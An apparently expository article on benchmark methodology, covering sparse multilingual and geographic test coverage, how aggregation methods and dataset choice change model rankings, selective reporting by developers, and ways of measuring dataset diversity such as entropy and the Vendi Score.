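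Many languages have very little test data. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, while 48 languages appear in only one. (The paper gives this as 36% or 37% of the languages, but 48 of 219 is 22%.) The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while most of the 160 languages with few resources have tests for one to three, often translation or sorting texts into categories. A model's list of supported languages can therefore consist mostly of languages in which nobody has tested its reasoning or safety.

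Developers also choose which results to publish. Of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 35% reported no results on multilingual datasets. The others mostly reported results on the same few benchmarks, and almost never on the locally written ones for African and Indian languages.

### Household photographs from rich and poor homes

Image recognition had a similar problem. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items in 264 homes in 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's first five guesses matched the label.

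Accuracy was about 10% lower for households earning less than $50 a month than for those earning more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems identified a piece of soap in a Nepalese home as food.

The systems' ordinary test scores wouldn't have shown this. One of the six had 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet, but ImageNet and two other popular collections contained few photographs from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to those places' populations. The collections' builders had usually found pictures by searching the web for English words. When DeVries and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, they got visibly different pictures.

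Some of the gap may come from Dollar Street's labels, a few of which name an object's function instead of the object. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A system that answers "mat" has described the picture correctly but may be marked wrong. The researchers added a description of each label's function and the usual name of the object in each picture, so these cases can be separated from real failures.

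Later models are more accurate but have not closed the income gap. *STAMP* (2026) found that better vision models were more accurate for all income groups on Dollar Street but gained more percentage points on higher-income homes. SigLIP 2, a Google DeepMind model that matches pictures with text, had only a slightly smaller income gap than its predecessor (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). SigLIP 2's training data included 109 languages, but 90% of the pairs of pictures and text came from English web pages.

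Versions of SigLIP 2 scored about 50% to 55% on Dollar Street but 91% to 95% on GeoDE, although both image sets contain photographs from many parts of the world. A reader therefore can't judge how hard a test is, or which weaknesses it can reveal, only from knowing that it is geographically diverse.

### What a representative test set could mean

*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) argues that calling a dataset "representative" means little until its builders say what and whom it represents. Of the 32 dataset and benchmark papers it reviews from a leading 2022 conference, a quarter claimed diversity and an eighth claimed representation, but only three explicitly considered groups of people when building the dataset.

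Bergman and colleagues mainly discuss representation for a practical reason, because a test that includes more groups can reveal more failures before a system is released. They also consider that some groups may have a right to have their experiences taken into account. Representation in the political sense goes further and gives people control over whether and how others use their data. A dataset could contain thousands of photographs of a community that had no say in their use. Some communities may prefer to be left out because inclusion requires surveillance.

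For the practical purpose, Bergman and colleagues recommend covering the variety of situations within each group. They give the example of a Portuguese hate speech filter. A random sample of posts would come mostly from Brazil, which has by far the most speakers, and would miss differences such as a word that means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful phrases as Brazil, the test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal as from Brazil, despite Portugal's smaller population.

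This differs from three simpler ways of dividing a test among countries.

| Rule | What it is good for |
|---|---|
| In proportion to population | Estimating average performance across everyone |
| Equal numbers per country | Giving each country the same influence on the total |
| A minimum number per group | Detecting poor performance in any one group |

A test can satisfy one of these rules and fail the others. If every country has the same number of test items, Iceland influences the score as much as India does. This makes sense for comparing countries but not for estimating how well a model serves the average person.

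### How many items a small group needs

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, divided among language groups in proportion to population. A group that makes up 1% of the population gets 10 items. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly for everyone else but only 70% for this group, its overall score falls from 90% to 89.8%, a drop too small to notice.

The group's own score isn't much help either. The model would be expected to get 7 of the 10 items right, but it has a 15% chance of getting 9 or 10 right and appearing to have no problem. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ items, the approximate 95% margin of error is

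$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $n = 10$, the margin is 28 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 10 points takes 81 items, and reducing it to 5 takes 323. A proportional benchmark would need about 32,300 items to include 323 from the group.

A benchmark can cover countries equally and still have too few items for each one. If the 1,000 items covered 50 countries equally, each would have 20, with a margin of error of 20 points. INCLUDE has up to 550 questions per language. A language that reaches this limit has a margin of about 4 points, but its 50 STEM questions alone would have a margin of 13.

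Giving the 10 items more weight would increase the group's influence on the total, but Bergman and colleagues point out that it couldn't make so few items more varied.

Having few test items from some regions can weaken a conclusion about geographic fairness. In *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026), people rated generated videos of tourist attractions, with 249 attractions in Europe, 67 in the Americas, 8 in Africa and 5 in Oceania. Average ratings were almost the same for Africa (3.00) and Europe (3.02), but the African average has a margin of error of about 0.6 because it covers only eight attractions.

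The researchers treated continents as equivalent if their averages differed by less than 1.0, a tolerance wider than any difference they observed. The Americas averaged 3.62, which differed from Europe's average by 0.6. With that many attractions, the gap is too large to plausibly be chance, yet the two counted as equivalent. Even with enough items, a test can miss a difference between groups if its tolerance is too wide.

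## How the choice of datasets changes which model ranks first

Many benchmarks consist of several datasets, and their builders combine each model's scores into one ranking. Which model ranks first can depend on both how they combine the scores and which datasets they include. A handful of datasets can be too few to represent everything people might do with a model. In this section, "domains" are groups of similar datasets, such as recordings made by human operators or tables of a similar size.

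### Turning several scores into one ranking

Researchers commonly use one of three methods:

- Mean score: average each model's scores over the datasets.
- Mean rank: rank the models on each dataset, then average each model's positions.
- Pairwise rating: treat each dataset as a match between every two models, then find the ratings that best fit the wins and losses.

Elo is a pairwise rating. If models $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the estimated chance that $i$ beats $j$ on a dataset is

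$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

The table applies all three methods to invented scores for three models on four datasets.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 70 | 74 | 66 |
| Retail | 68 | 73 | 70 |
| Medicine | 71 | 72 | 65 |
| Weather | 95 | 76 | 74 |
| Mean score | 76 | 73.75 | 68.75 |
| Mean rank | 2.00 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Elo, with A set to 1000 | 1000 | 1247 | 753 |

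A has the best mean score because its 19-point lead on weather outweighs three narrow losses to B. B wins by the other two methods, which ignore the size of a win. *CalArena* (2026) lists this as a weakness of rank-based methods. Mean rank also treats the gap between first and fifth place as equal to the gap between 21st and 25th, although the second is often negligible.

Averaging raw scores can give one dataset far more influence than another. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) gives the example of two datasets with typical errors of about 0.1 and about 100, where the second would almost entirely determine the average.

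When every model runs on every dataset and there are no ties, mean rank and pairwise ratings such as Elo put the models in the same order, because both orders depend only on how many head-to-head comparisons each model wins. Whether to count the size of a win matters more. Elo ignores it, which is how RealMLP could lead BeyondArena on Elo while TabPFN-2.6 had the smaller average gap from the best model.

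### When the mix of datasets matters

If dataset $d$ has weight $w_d$, and the weights add up to 1, the difference between two models' mean scores is

$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \sum_d w_d\,(s_{A,d} - s_{B,d})$$

Changing the datasets' weights, like changing a benchmark's mix of domains, can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on at least one dataset. B beats C on all four datasets, so no selection from them could put C first. But A beats B on weather and loses to it on the other three. By mean score, A leads in all eight possible subsets that include weather, and B leads in the seven that don't.

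Mean rank is less sensitive to a large gap on one dataset, but it still depends on how many similar datasets are included. Of the existing datasets, weather must be the only one used for A to lead outright by mean rank. Adding four more weather datasets with similar results would also put A first, with a mean rank of 1.5 against 1.625 for B.

A subset can also be harder than the full benchmark without changing the ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) separates score shifts shared by all models from those specific to each model. If the model-specific shifts are small, the subset ranks the models in roughly the same order as the full benchmark, even though their scores differ.

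When two models are nearly tied, even small differences in their strengths can affect which ranks first. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored language models on questions that didn't particularly favour any one family of models. The new rankings stayed close to the originals, with Kendall's tau between 0.900 and 0.948, where 1 means an identical order. But the order of nearly tied models could still depend on which questions the test included. Zheng and Yang recommend that anyone who reports a lead of less than one point also check whether it holds when the questions change.

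### The benchmark lottery

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) made an early and broad case that a method can look superior because it suits the tasks its research community happened to adopt. In one test, they took the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE with eight English tasks, and recalculated the ranking for every possible combination of tasks. Across the 70 combinations of four tasks, six different models ranked first.

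That number doesn't show how often the winner changed, since one model could have won 65 of the 70 combinations. Many of the 55 models were also variants of the same basic design, so the top scores may have been close in some combinations.

Dehghani and colleagues give separate results for five tasks in the Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five. They argue that averaging scores favours all-round models, even though a user may need a specialist.

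Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, analysed 4,576 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. Removing MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, moved the leader to fourth place. Yet the ranking as a whole hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

MMLU-Pro ranked the models almost exactly as another of the six benchmarks did, so the equally weighted average counted what those two measure about twice. When Sha and Zhao used random weights instead, a different model came first in 38% of trials, or in 12% when the random weights stayed close to equal. First place probably gets the most attention, but it is the least reliable part of the ranking because there are thousands of models and many are close in ability.

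### How often a smaller set gives a different winner

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how often the choice of datasets changes which algorithm ranks first. They studied offline policy learning, in which software learns to control something, such as a simulated robot, from recordings of earlier behaviour. They tuned ten algorithms extensively on up to 114 datasets, so that poor settings would be less likely to decide the result.

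One study drew random subsets of its 57 datasets that involve continuous movement, and compared the algorithm that ranked first on each subset with the one that ranked first on all 57. It scored algorithms with two metrics. The first is the average of an algorithm's scores after discarding the top and bottom quarters. The second is how far, on average, the algorithm fell short of the person or program whose behavior was recorded in the datasets.

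| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner under both metrics |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.70% |
| 12 | 23.80% |
| 15 | 20.80% |
| 20 | 15.45% |
| 25 | About 10% |

An algorithm called ACT ranked first on the full set of datasets, but Omi and colleagues found a subset of 10 on which Decision Transformer ranked first and a subset of 12 on which a third algorithm, BCQ, ranked first. Subsets of this size are realistic, since the paper that introduced Decision Transformer used 12 datasets for its tests of continuous movement.

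The percentages compare each subset with the full set of 57 datasets it came from, so disagreement must fall to zero when the subset includes all 57. They show how well a small benchmark predicts the result of a larger one built from the same pool. The algorithm that ranks first on all 57 might still not be the best for the wider range of tasks it could face.

### Datasets compared with other causes of instability

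Dataset choice is one of several decisions that can change a ranking. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared how four of these decisions affect rankings of algorithms that detect anomalies, or unusual cases such as fraudulent payments. They ran seven algorithms on data from a collection of 690 datasets, varying one decision at a time. They measured a ranking's instability by taking the standard deviation of each algorithm's rank and averaging it over the algorithms.

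| Decision | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Which datasets to use, and how many | Large |
| Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) | Large |
| Evaluation metric | Smaller but noticeable |
| Random seed (the number that fixes the chance steps in a run) | Negligible |

The typical instability was about 0.34 places, while the average ranks of the best and worst algorithms differed by only 1.51 places. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets, which reduced the instability to about 0.2 places. Beyond some point, adding datasets helped little because the other decisions still caused variation.

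Other fields show a similar pattern. In policy learning, Omi and colleagues found that changing an algorithm's hyperparameters altered its score more than changing the random seed in 92% of the cases they examined. In *RankShift*, Afolabi and Lee (2026) tested 16 models that convert page images into text. The models' rankings on different types of page agreed less (average Kendall's tau of 0.475) than their rankings under different text-similarity metrics (about 0.78). However, the way the scoring software matched a model's text to the reference text could matter at least as much as the type of page.

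Klüttermann and colleagues conclude that benchmark selection alone can't easily make a consistently weak algorithm competitive. Of the seven anomaly detectors they compared, five came first in more than 10% of the benchmark settings, but one came first in only 1 of 1,016 settings and another never did. The researchers sampled the settings at random, though, and someone who picks datasets deliberately has more power to mislead.

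### Random error and systematic error

A ranking can be wrong because the benchmark uses too few datasets or because the pool they come from is skewed. Adding datasets from the same pool reduces the random error caused by having too few, but not the systematic error caused by the skew.

Let $\mu_{\text{pool}}$ be the average gap between two models over the pool and $\mu_{\text{target}}$ the average gap over the target population. If individual gaps have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the builders draw $n$ datasets independently, the expected squared error is

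$$(\mu_{\text{pool}} - \mu_{\text{target}})^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Only the second term contains $n$. Suppose that users work with small and large tables equally often, and that Model A leads Model B by 4 points on small tables but trails by 6 on large ones. On average, B is better for these users by 1 point. But if 80% of the tables in the pool are small, A leads by 2 points on the pool. If the standard deviation is 10 points, adding datasets has the following effect.

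| Datasets drawn | 95% margin of error | Chance that A comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±6.2 points | 74% |
| 100 | ±2.0 points | 98% |
| 400 | ±1.0 point | Over 99.9% |

The builders have a reasonable chance of picking the right model by luck with 10 datasets, but will almost certainly pick the wrong one with 400. Their typical interval with 400 datasets, 1 to 3 points in A's favour, excludes the correct value. The ranking is then very stable, but it reflects performance on the pool rather than on the users' data. Foundation models' lead on TabArena's small, randomly split tables would mislead someone with large tables in the same way.

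Weighting the tables to match the mix that users have would correct this error, and choosing dissimilar datasets might reduce it, but only if the pool contains some large tables.

Omi and colleagues grouped 57 datasets by how the recordings were made and found some evidence that the best algorithm differs systematically between groups. ACT did best on recordings of people, Decision Transformer on data generated partly or wholly by imitation, and BCQ on scripted behaviour. IQL had the highest trimmed average on recordings from software that had learned by trial and error, which made up 32 of the 57 datasets. If a benchmark used only recordings from such software, adding more datasets would probably make IQL more likely to rank first.

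The average Kendall's tau between the groups' rankings was about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. If small group size were the only reason for the low agreement, the two figures should be similar. But the difference is modest, and one group has only four datasets. The type of recording may also overlap with the type of task, since BCQ led on a set of maze tasks as well as on scripted data.

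Convenience can skew a collection of datasets, and curators sometimes recognise this in their own. Researchers use the UCR archive, a collection of time series (measurements taken in sequence), to test classification methods. Its maintainers, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, acknowledge in *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) that it reflects its founder's interests in insects, anthropology and astronomy. It also favours data they could easily produce with a cheap scanner or camera, and it has no datasets that raise privacy concerns. Adding more outlines of leaves and fish would not show how a method performs on brain scans.

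*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) argues that adding more tasks of the same kind isn't enough to establish that one model is better than another. The study covers ten leaderboards and checks whether the model with the better mean score leads by a meaningful amount, wins on most tasks, and keeps its lead when a few tasks are removed. On average, about 54% of the comparisons between leading models failed at least one check. For MMLU, the failure rates were about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

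That last result is weaker evidence than it appears. The checks mostly measure how much two models' strengths vary between subjects, which a larger sample wouldn't be expected to change. Adding subjects does make the mean score more precise. Oh's more useful point is that a model can have a precisely measured lead in the mean and still lose on many individual subjects.

### Choosing datasets after seeing the results

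A developer who can run many tests and publish only some of them can search for a small subset of datasets on which their model happens to win. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this could go with 13 forecasting models. Selecting four datasets, a number the paper describes as typical of published studies, could make 46% of the models look like the best and 77% look like one of the top three. With six datasets, 77% could still be presented as among the top three.

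Dau and colleagues showed that dataset selection can make even a pointless method look good. They invented one that discards the first quarter of every time series before comparing it with others. It beat the standard method on all 20 datasets in a set picked after the fact. Across the 85 datasets then in the archive, it won by at least one percentage point on 19 and lost or drew on 66, and some of the losses were large. This is consistent with the finding that weak anomaly detectors rarely win, because the method had to beat only one rival, on datasets chosen for that purpose.

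A developer can also choose a domain that suits the model. For example, the developer of IQL could report results only on recordings from software that learned by trial and error. Unlike a result from a lucky subset, this one would probably hold up on more datasets of the same kind, so repeating the test would not expose the problem. The report would be fair only if it limited its claim to such recordings, rather than claiming that IQL was best at policy learning in general.

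Developers who commit to a list of datasets before running the tests can't search the results for a subset that favours their model, but they can still choose datasets from a domain they already know suits it. From about 2006 to 2011, users of the UCR archive had to pledge informally to test on every dataset, but some reported results on only a subset. Using a subset can be justified, and Dau and colleagues praise researchers who explain their reasons, such as a team that used 17 small datasets because its method was slow.

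### What confidence intervals over datasets express

Researchers often estimate the uncertainty of a ranking by bootstrapping. They draw datasets at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with, and then recalculate the ratings. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's ratings. This range estimates how much a rating might have changed if the benchmark's builders had drawn different datasets from the same pool.

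*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains that researchers should count datasets as independent results, not the repeated training and test splits of one dataset. If a benchmark had 20 datasets with nine splits each, treating all 180 results as independent could make the uncertainty intervals about three times too narrow. Near-duplicate datasets cause the same problem, and the usual calculation doesn't detect them.

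Two models' intervals can also overlap when one model is better than the other. Both models' scores may rise and fall together because some datasets are easier than others, while one model stays slightly ahead on nearly all of them. An interval for the difference between their scores, calculated on the same datasets, tests more directly whether one model is better.

An interval computed by resampling a benchmark's pages leaves out the error from a skewed pool, as does the margin of error for a set of questions. Afolabi and Lee found that dots.ocr ranked first across all the pages in their benchmark but tenth on academic literature. Resampling all the pages would roughly preserve the mix of page types, so a narrow interval around the overall score would be of little help to a university library that wants to know how well the model reads journal articles.

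An ordinary confidence interval also doesn't account for datasets chosen after the results were known. The method that discards a quarter of the data won on all 20 of its selected datasets, so it would also have a 100% win rate in every bootstrap sample of them, and the interval would show no uncertainty.

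## Defining and measuring the diversity of a dataset

Adding datasets can correct a skewed benchmark only if the new ones differ from those already in it. To check this, or any claim that a dataset is diverse, builders need a definition of diversity and a way to measure it. Researchers have proposed many measures, and the same dataset can look varied by one measure and repetitive by another. In this section, "domains" are the categories, usually subjects, that people use to sort a dataset's items.

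### What builders mean by "diverse"

In *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024), Zhao, Andrews and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as diverse. They found the dataset papers by searching abstracts from leading conferences for words beginning with "divers" or "bias". The search ended in September 2022, before most benchmarks for chatbots and agents existed.

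Dataset creators gave an explicit reason for needing diverse data for only 52.9% of the datasets. In 74.8% of cases, they "seldom addressed" the limits of their method, which presumably means that the dataset's paper didn't discuss them. "Diverse" could refer to clothing, weather, verbs, forms of conversation or the annotators' personalities. Creators also measured the same kind of diversity differently. For example, the images in one dataset were sorted into nine kinds of weather and those in another into three.

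Zhao and colleagues recommend three steps that social scientists use to measure abstract properties:

1. Define the property. One team wanted photographs from more parts of the world because earlier collections came mostly from America and Europe, and classifiers did worse on pictures from elsewhere.
2. Choose something observable that stands for it, such as the number of countries in which photographers worked.
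3. Test whether the resulting measurement is reliable and valid.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result. Dataset builders can check whether annotators agree, or collect the data again by the same method and see whether the mix stays the same. A changed mix doesn't prove that the method is bad, because the source itself may have changed, as Reddit posts would during an election. Seeking agreement between annotators can even reduce diversity if the aim is to record a range of opinions, because keeping only the majority's answer removes minority opinions.

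A valid measure of a dataset's diversity should pass two tests. First, it should agree with other measures of the same property, so a model trained on one geographically diverse dataset should do about as well on another. Second, it should not correlate with measures of unrelated properties. An early dataset of questions about pictures failed the second test. Its creators wanted varied questions, but the answer to questions beginning "Do you see a ..." was usually yes, so a model could score well without looking at the picture.

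Dataset creators relied on a new model's performance as evidence of diversity for 48.5% of the datasets. Zhao and colleagues object that a model can improve by learning shortcuts, so its performance doesn't measure the data's diversity.

They apply the three steps to Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million photographs with 1.1 billion outlines of objects. Its builders defined diversity by country, national income, and the number, size and shape of the objects. They inferred the country from place names in each caption, which can confuse the US state of Georgia with the country. They also compared the outlines with those in older collections and found more variety in size and number. But they did not check whether objects from different regions look different in the data, which is the main reason to want geographic diversity. They also did not publish the photographers' instructions,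 so outsiders cannot tell whether the variety was deliberate or a by-product of collecting so many pictures.

### Variety, balance and disparity

In 2007 science policy researcher Andy Stirling divided diversity into three components that had appeared separately in ecology, economics and other fields. Each row of the table compares two imaginary 100-question benchmarks that differ mainly in one component.

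| Component | Question | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | How many categories are there? | 50 law, 50 medicine | 25 each of law, medicine, history and coding |
| Balance | How evenly do items fall into them? | 85 law, 5 each of medicine, history and coding | 25 each of law, medicine, history and coding |
| Disparity | How different are the categories? | 25 each of tax, contract, family and criminal law | 25 each of law, medicine, history and coding |

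Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, holds that a proper measure of diversity should include all three, since increasing any of them makes a collection more diverse. Variety cannot exceed the number of categories in the classification, so a benchmark builder who files every legal question under "law" will count one category where a law professor might count thirty.

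### The effective number of domains

Shannon entropy combines variety and balance. If domain $d$ has a share $b_d$ of the items, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_d b_d \log b_d$$

Entropy is zero when every item belongs to one domain and highest when all domains have equal shares. Its exponential, $e^H$, is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of domains. This number is 4 for four domains with equal shares, but falls to 1.8 if the shares are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%.

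Django supplies 46% of the items in SWE-benchVerified, so even if the other eleven projects had equal shares, the effective number of projects would be only about 7.3. The effective number of programming languages is 1, because every project uses Python, and the effective number of kinds of work is also 1, because every item asks for a repair. The result depends on which categories are counted, so a claim that SWE-bench Verified is or isn't diverse has no clear meaning without naming them.

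Entropy also leaves out disparity. A benchmark split equally among four branches of law has the same entropy as one split equally among law, medicine, history and coding. A measure can distinguish these two benchmarks only if it accounts for how similar the items or categories are.

### Averaging the distances between items

Most recent measures of diversity use embeddings to compare items. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text, image or recording. Developers train the model so that similar items get similar lists. Researchers can then treat each item as a point in space and calculate the distances between points.

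The simplest measure, and a very common one, is mean pairwise distance. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, the average over all pairs of $n$ items is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

The mean distance between pairs of questions can be higher for a set that repeats questions than for one that doesn't. For example, on a scale from 0 for pure arithmetic to 1 for pure literary interpretation, four questions at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have a mean distance of 0.56. Two copies of the question at 0 and two of the question at 1 have a mean distance of 0.67, even though that set contains only two different questions.

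Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose three rules for a diversity measure. The score should rise when items become more different from each other. A collection with duplicates should not score higher than one that is intuitively more diverse. Small changes in the items should change the score only slightly. The average distance between items breaks the rule about duplicates, as does the largest distance between any two items. They found two measures that satisfy all three rules, but both take too much computation to be practical.

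### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend the idea of an effective number to items that may be partly similar. The user first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items. In the examples here, it gives 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities between all $n$ items form a table $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. If $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

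$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The eigenvalues describe how much of the collection's variation lies along each independent direction. They are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they can replace the domain shares in the entropy formula. If all items within a domain were identical and items from different domains were unrelated, the eigenvalues would equal the domain shares, and the score would equal the effective number of domains.

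The table shows the score for five sets of four items.

| Four items | Nonzero eigenvalues of $K/4$ | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 3/4, 1/4 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, with a similarity of 0.5 between the pairs | 3/4, 1/4 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 |

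Two of the sets score 1.75, one because it is poorly balanced and the other because its two evenly sized groups resemble each other. A builder can't tell from the score alone whether to even out the groups or replace one with something more different.

The Vendi Score does better than average distance on the imaginary scale of questions. With similarity defined as 1 minus distance, the four evenly spaced questions score 2.7 and the two pairs of copies score 2.0. Friedman and Dieng found a similar disagreement when they compared programs that generate molecules. One program was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but the least diverse by Vendi Score, because it had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

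A comparison of languages shows how the score reflects disparity. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) described each language by its grammatical features in *emb-diversity*, a paper about their software for calculating such measures. Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German together scored 1.3, while Dutch, Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba scored 2.4. A count of languages would give 4 for both groups.

### A test of 21 measures

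*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, October 2026) presents EmbDivBench, which tests whether a diversity measure ranks datasets of known diversity correctly. The paper sorts 21 measures into four families.

| Family | What it summarizes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | Distances between pairs of items | Mean pairwise distance |
| Geometry-based | The shape or extent of the cloud of points | Volume of the smallest convex shape around the points |
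| Distribution-based | How evenly the items spread out in the space | Vendi Score |
| Graph-based | A network that links the items | Graph entropy |

Graph entropy starts with the distances from one item to all the others, turns them into shares of their total, and calculates the entropy of those shares. The sum over all items is

$$G = -\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} f_{ij}\log f_{ij}, \qquad f_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_k d_{ik}}$$

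It is highest when every item is equally far from all the others.

For each component, the researchers built a series of five datasets with 10,000 items each. To vary variety, they raised the number of categories from 10 to 50. To vary balance, they kept 50 categories and moved from equal shares to one category having half the items. To vary disparity, they spread 50 categories over 10 to 50 broader groups, assuming that categories from different groups are less alike. They built each series with simulated points and again with Wikipedia sentences, using Wikipedia's topics as categories, and repeated each series five times.

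Su, Wegmann and colleagues scored each measure by the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the true ordering. Six measures scored at least 0.9 on all three components with simulated data, but none did with Wikipedia text. The average score for mean pairwise distance was about half as high with Wikipedia text as with simulated data. They advise against using mean pairwise distance because the Vendi Score and graph entropy beat it on every component with both kinds of data.

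On Wikipedia text, results also differed by component:

- Variety: Mean pairwise distance was weak with the main embedding model. The researchers recommend two other measures over all three discussed here. One averages each item's distance to its nearest neighbour, and the other, MST dispersion, adds up the shortest set of links that connects every item.
- Balance: Graph entropy is the recommended measure, and mean pairwise distance was weak again.
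- Disparity: This was the hardest component for the measures as a group. Graph entropy reached 0.80 with the main embedding model but only 0.50 with another. MST dispersion averaged 0.70 over three models, against 0.61 for graph entropy, so it is the more dependable choice.

Averaged over the components, graph entropy was highest at 0.88, and the Vendi Score reached 0.77. No measure responded to only one component, so a rise in any of these scores could come from more categories, a more even mix of them, or greater differences between them. A dataset builder would have to look at the data to find out which.

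One of the researchers read 750 of the Wikipedia sentences and found that 17.9% were not about their assigned topic, though the error rate was similar across the five levels. The test uses large steps, such as going from 10 categories to 20, and checks only whether the order is right, so it doesn't show what size of difference matters.

That gap is awkward for graph entropy. The *emb-diversity* paper applies three measures to 1,000 lines of text, drawn first from news alone and then from wider and wider mixes of sources.

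| Sources | Vendi Score | Graph entropy | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.1 | 6,898.4 | 0.812 |
| News and scientific abstracts | 137.6 | 6,897.5 | 0.917 |
| The above and GitHub | 178.8 | 6,900.9 | 0.941 |
| The above and YouTube | 202.7 | 6,902.2 | 0.952 |

The Vendi Score more than doubles, while graph entropy barely changes and even falls slightly when the scientific abstracts are added. The highest possible graph entropy for 1,000 items is about 6,907, and the news lines already reach 99.9% of that. Graph entropy ordered the Wikipedia datasets best on average, but its values are hard to interpret. They also grow with the number of items, so they can't be used to compare datasets of different sizes.

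Human judgement is another possible standard. *PLDiv* (2026) compares four measures, including the Vendi Score and a new one it introduces, with people's ratings of how varied sets of texts were. The new measure did consistently well on dialogue replies and completed prompts, but results for stories were less consistent. People's idea of variety may therefore depend on the kind of text.

### How the embedding changes the answer

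Every measure in EmbDivBench depends on an embedding, and different embeddings capture different features. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues compared about 800 essays written by people with a similar number written by language models on the same topics. They used one embedding that reflects meaning and another that reflects writing style.

| Measure | Meaning: people | Meaning: models | Style: people | Style: models |
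|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The two collections look about equally diverse in meaning, as expected for essays on the same topics, but the human essays vary much more in style. Similarly, an embedding of meaning would probably show high diversity for a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, even though every item has the same format.

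The Vendi Score's unit also changes with the embedding. In another experiment, two speakers took turns reading 327 sentences, and the recordings scored 12.6. This "effective number" is higher than two only because recordings of the same voice aren't exactly alike. With five speakers, the score was 26.5. The increase is useful, but nobody could work out the number of speakers from the score.

Embeddings of the same general kind can also give different results. In EmbDivBench, mean pairwise distance tracked balance well with one model of sentence meaning and poorly with another. Su, Wegmann and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the embedding responds to the kind of diversity the user cares about. For a benchmark of legal questions, a builder could collect one set of questions that lawyers consider very different and another that they consider near-duplicates, then check whether the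 measure gives the first set a higher diversity score.

### Diversity scores and model performance

People often want diverse training data because they expect it to produce better models. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*. They trained image classifiers on different subsets of handwritten digits and chest X-rays and checked whether the subsets with higher diversity scores gave better results.

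The X-ray classifiers had to recognize a collapsed lung. The table gives the Vendi Score of each training set under three similarity functions, one based on raw pixels, one on edge directions, and one on features from a network trained on ImageNet. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random patient with a collapsed lung as more likely to have one than a random patient without, so random guessing gives 0.5.

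| Training images | Vendi: pixels | Vendi: edges | Vendi: network | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.96 | 28.49 | 5.24 | 0.796 |
| Women only | 3.09 | 27.46 | 5.19 | 0.762 |
| Men only | 2.75 | 21.94 | 5.07 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanner only | 2.87 | 23.50 | 6.07 | 0.652 |
| ImagingDynamics scanner only | 2.56 | 23.29 | 3.96 | 0.546 |

Each of the three versions of the Vendi Score ranks a different set as the most diverse. The best classifier was trained on images of men, which scored low on all three. That set included more cases of collapsed lung than the images of women (196 versus 110), which may matter more than how varied the images look.

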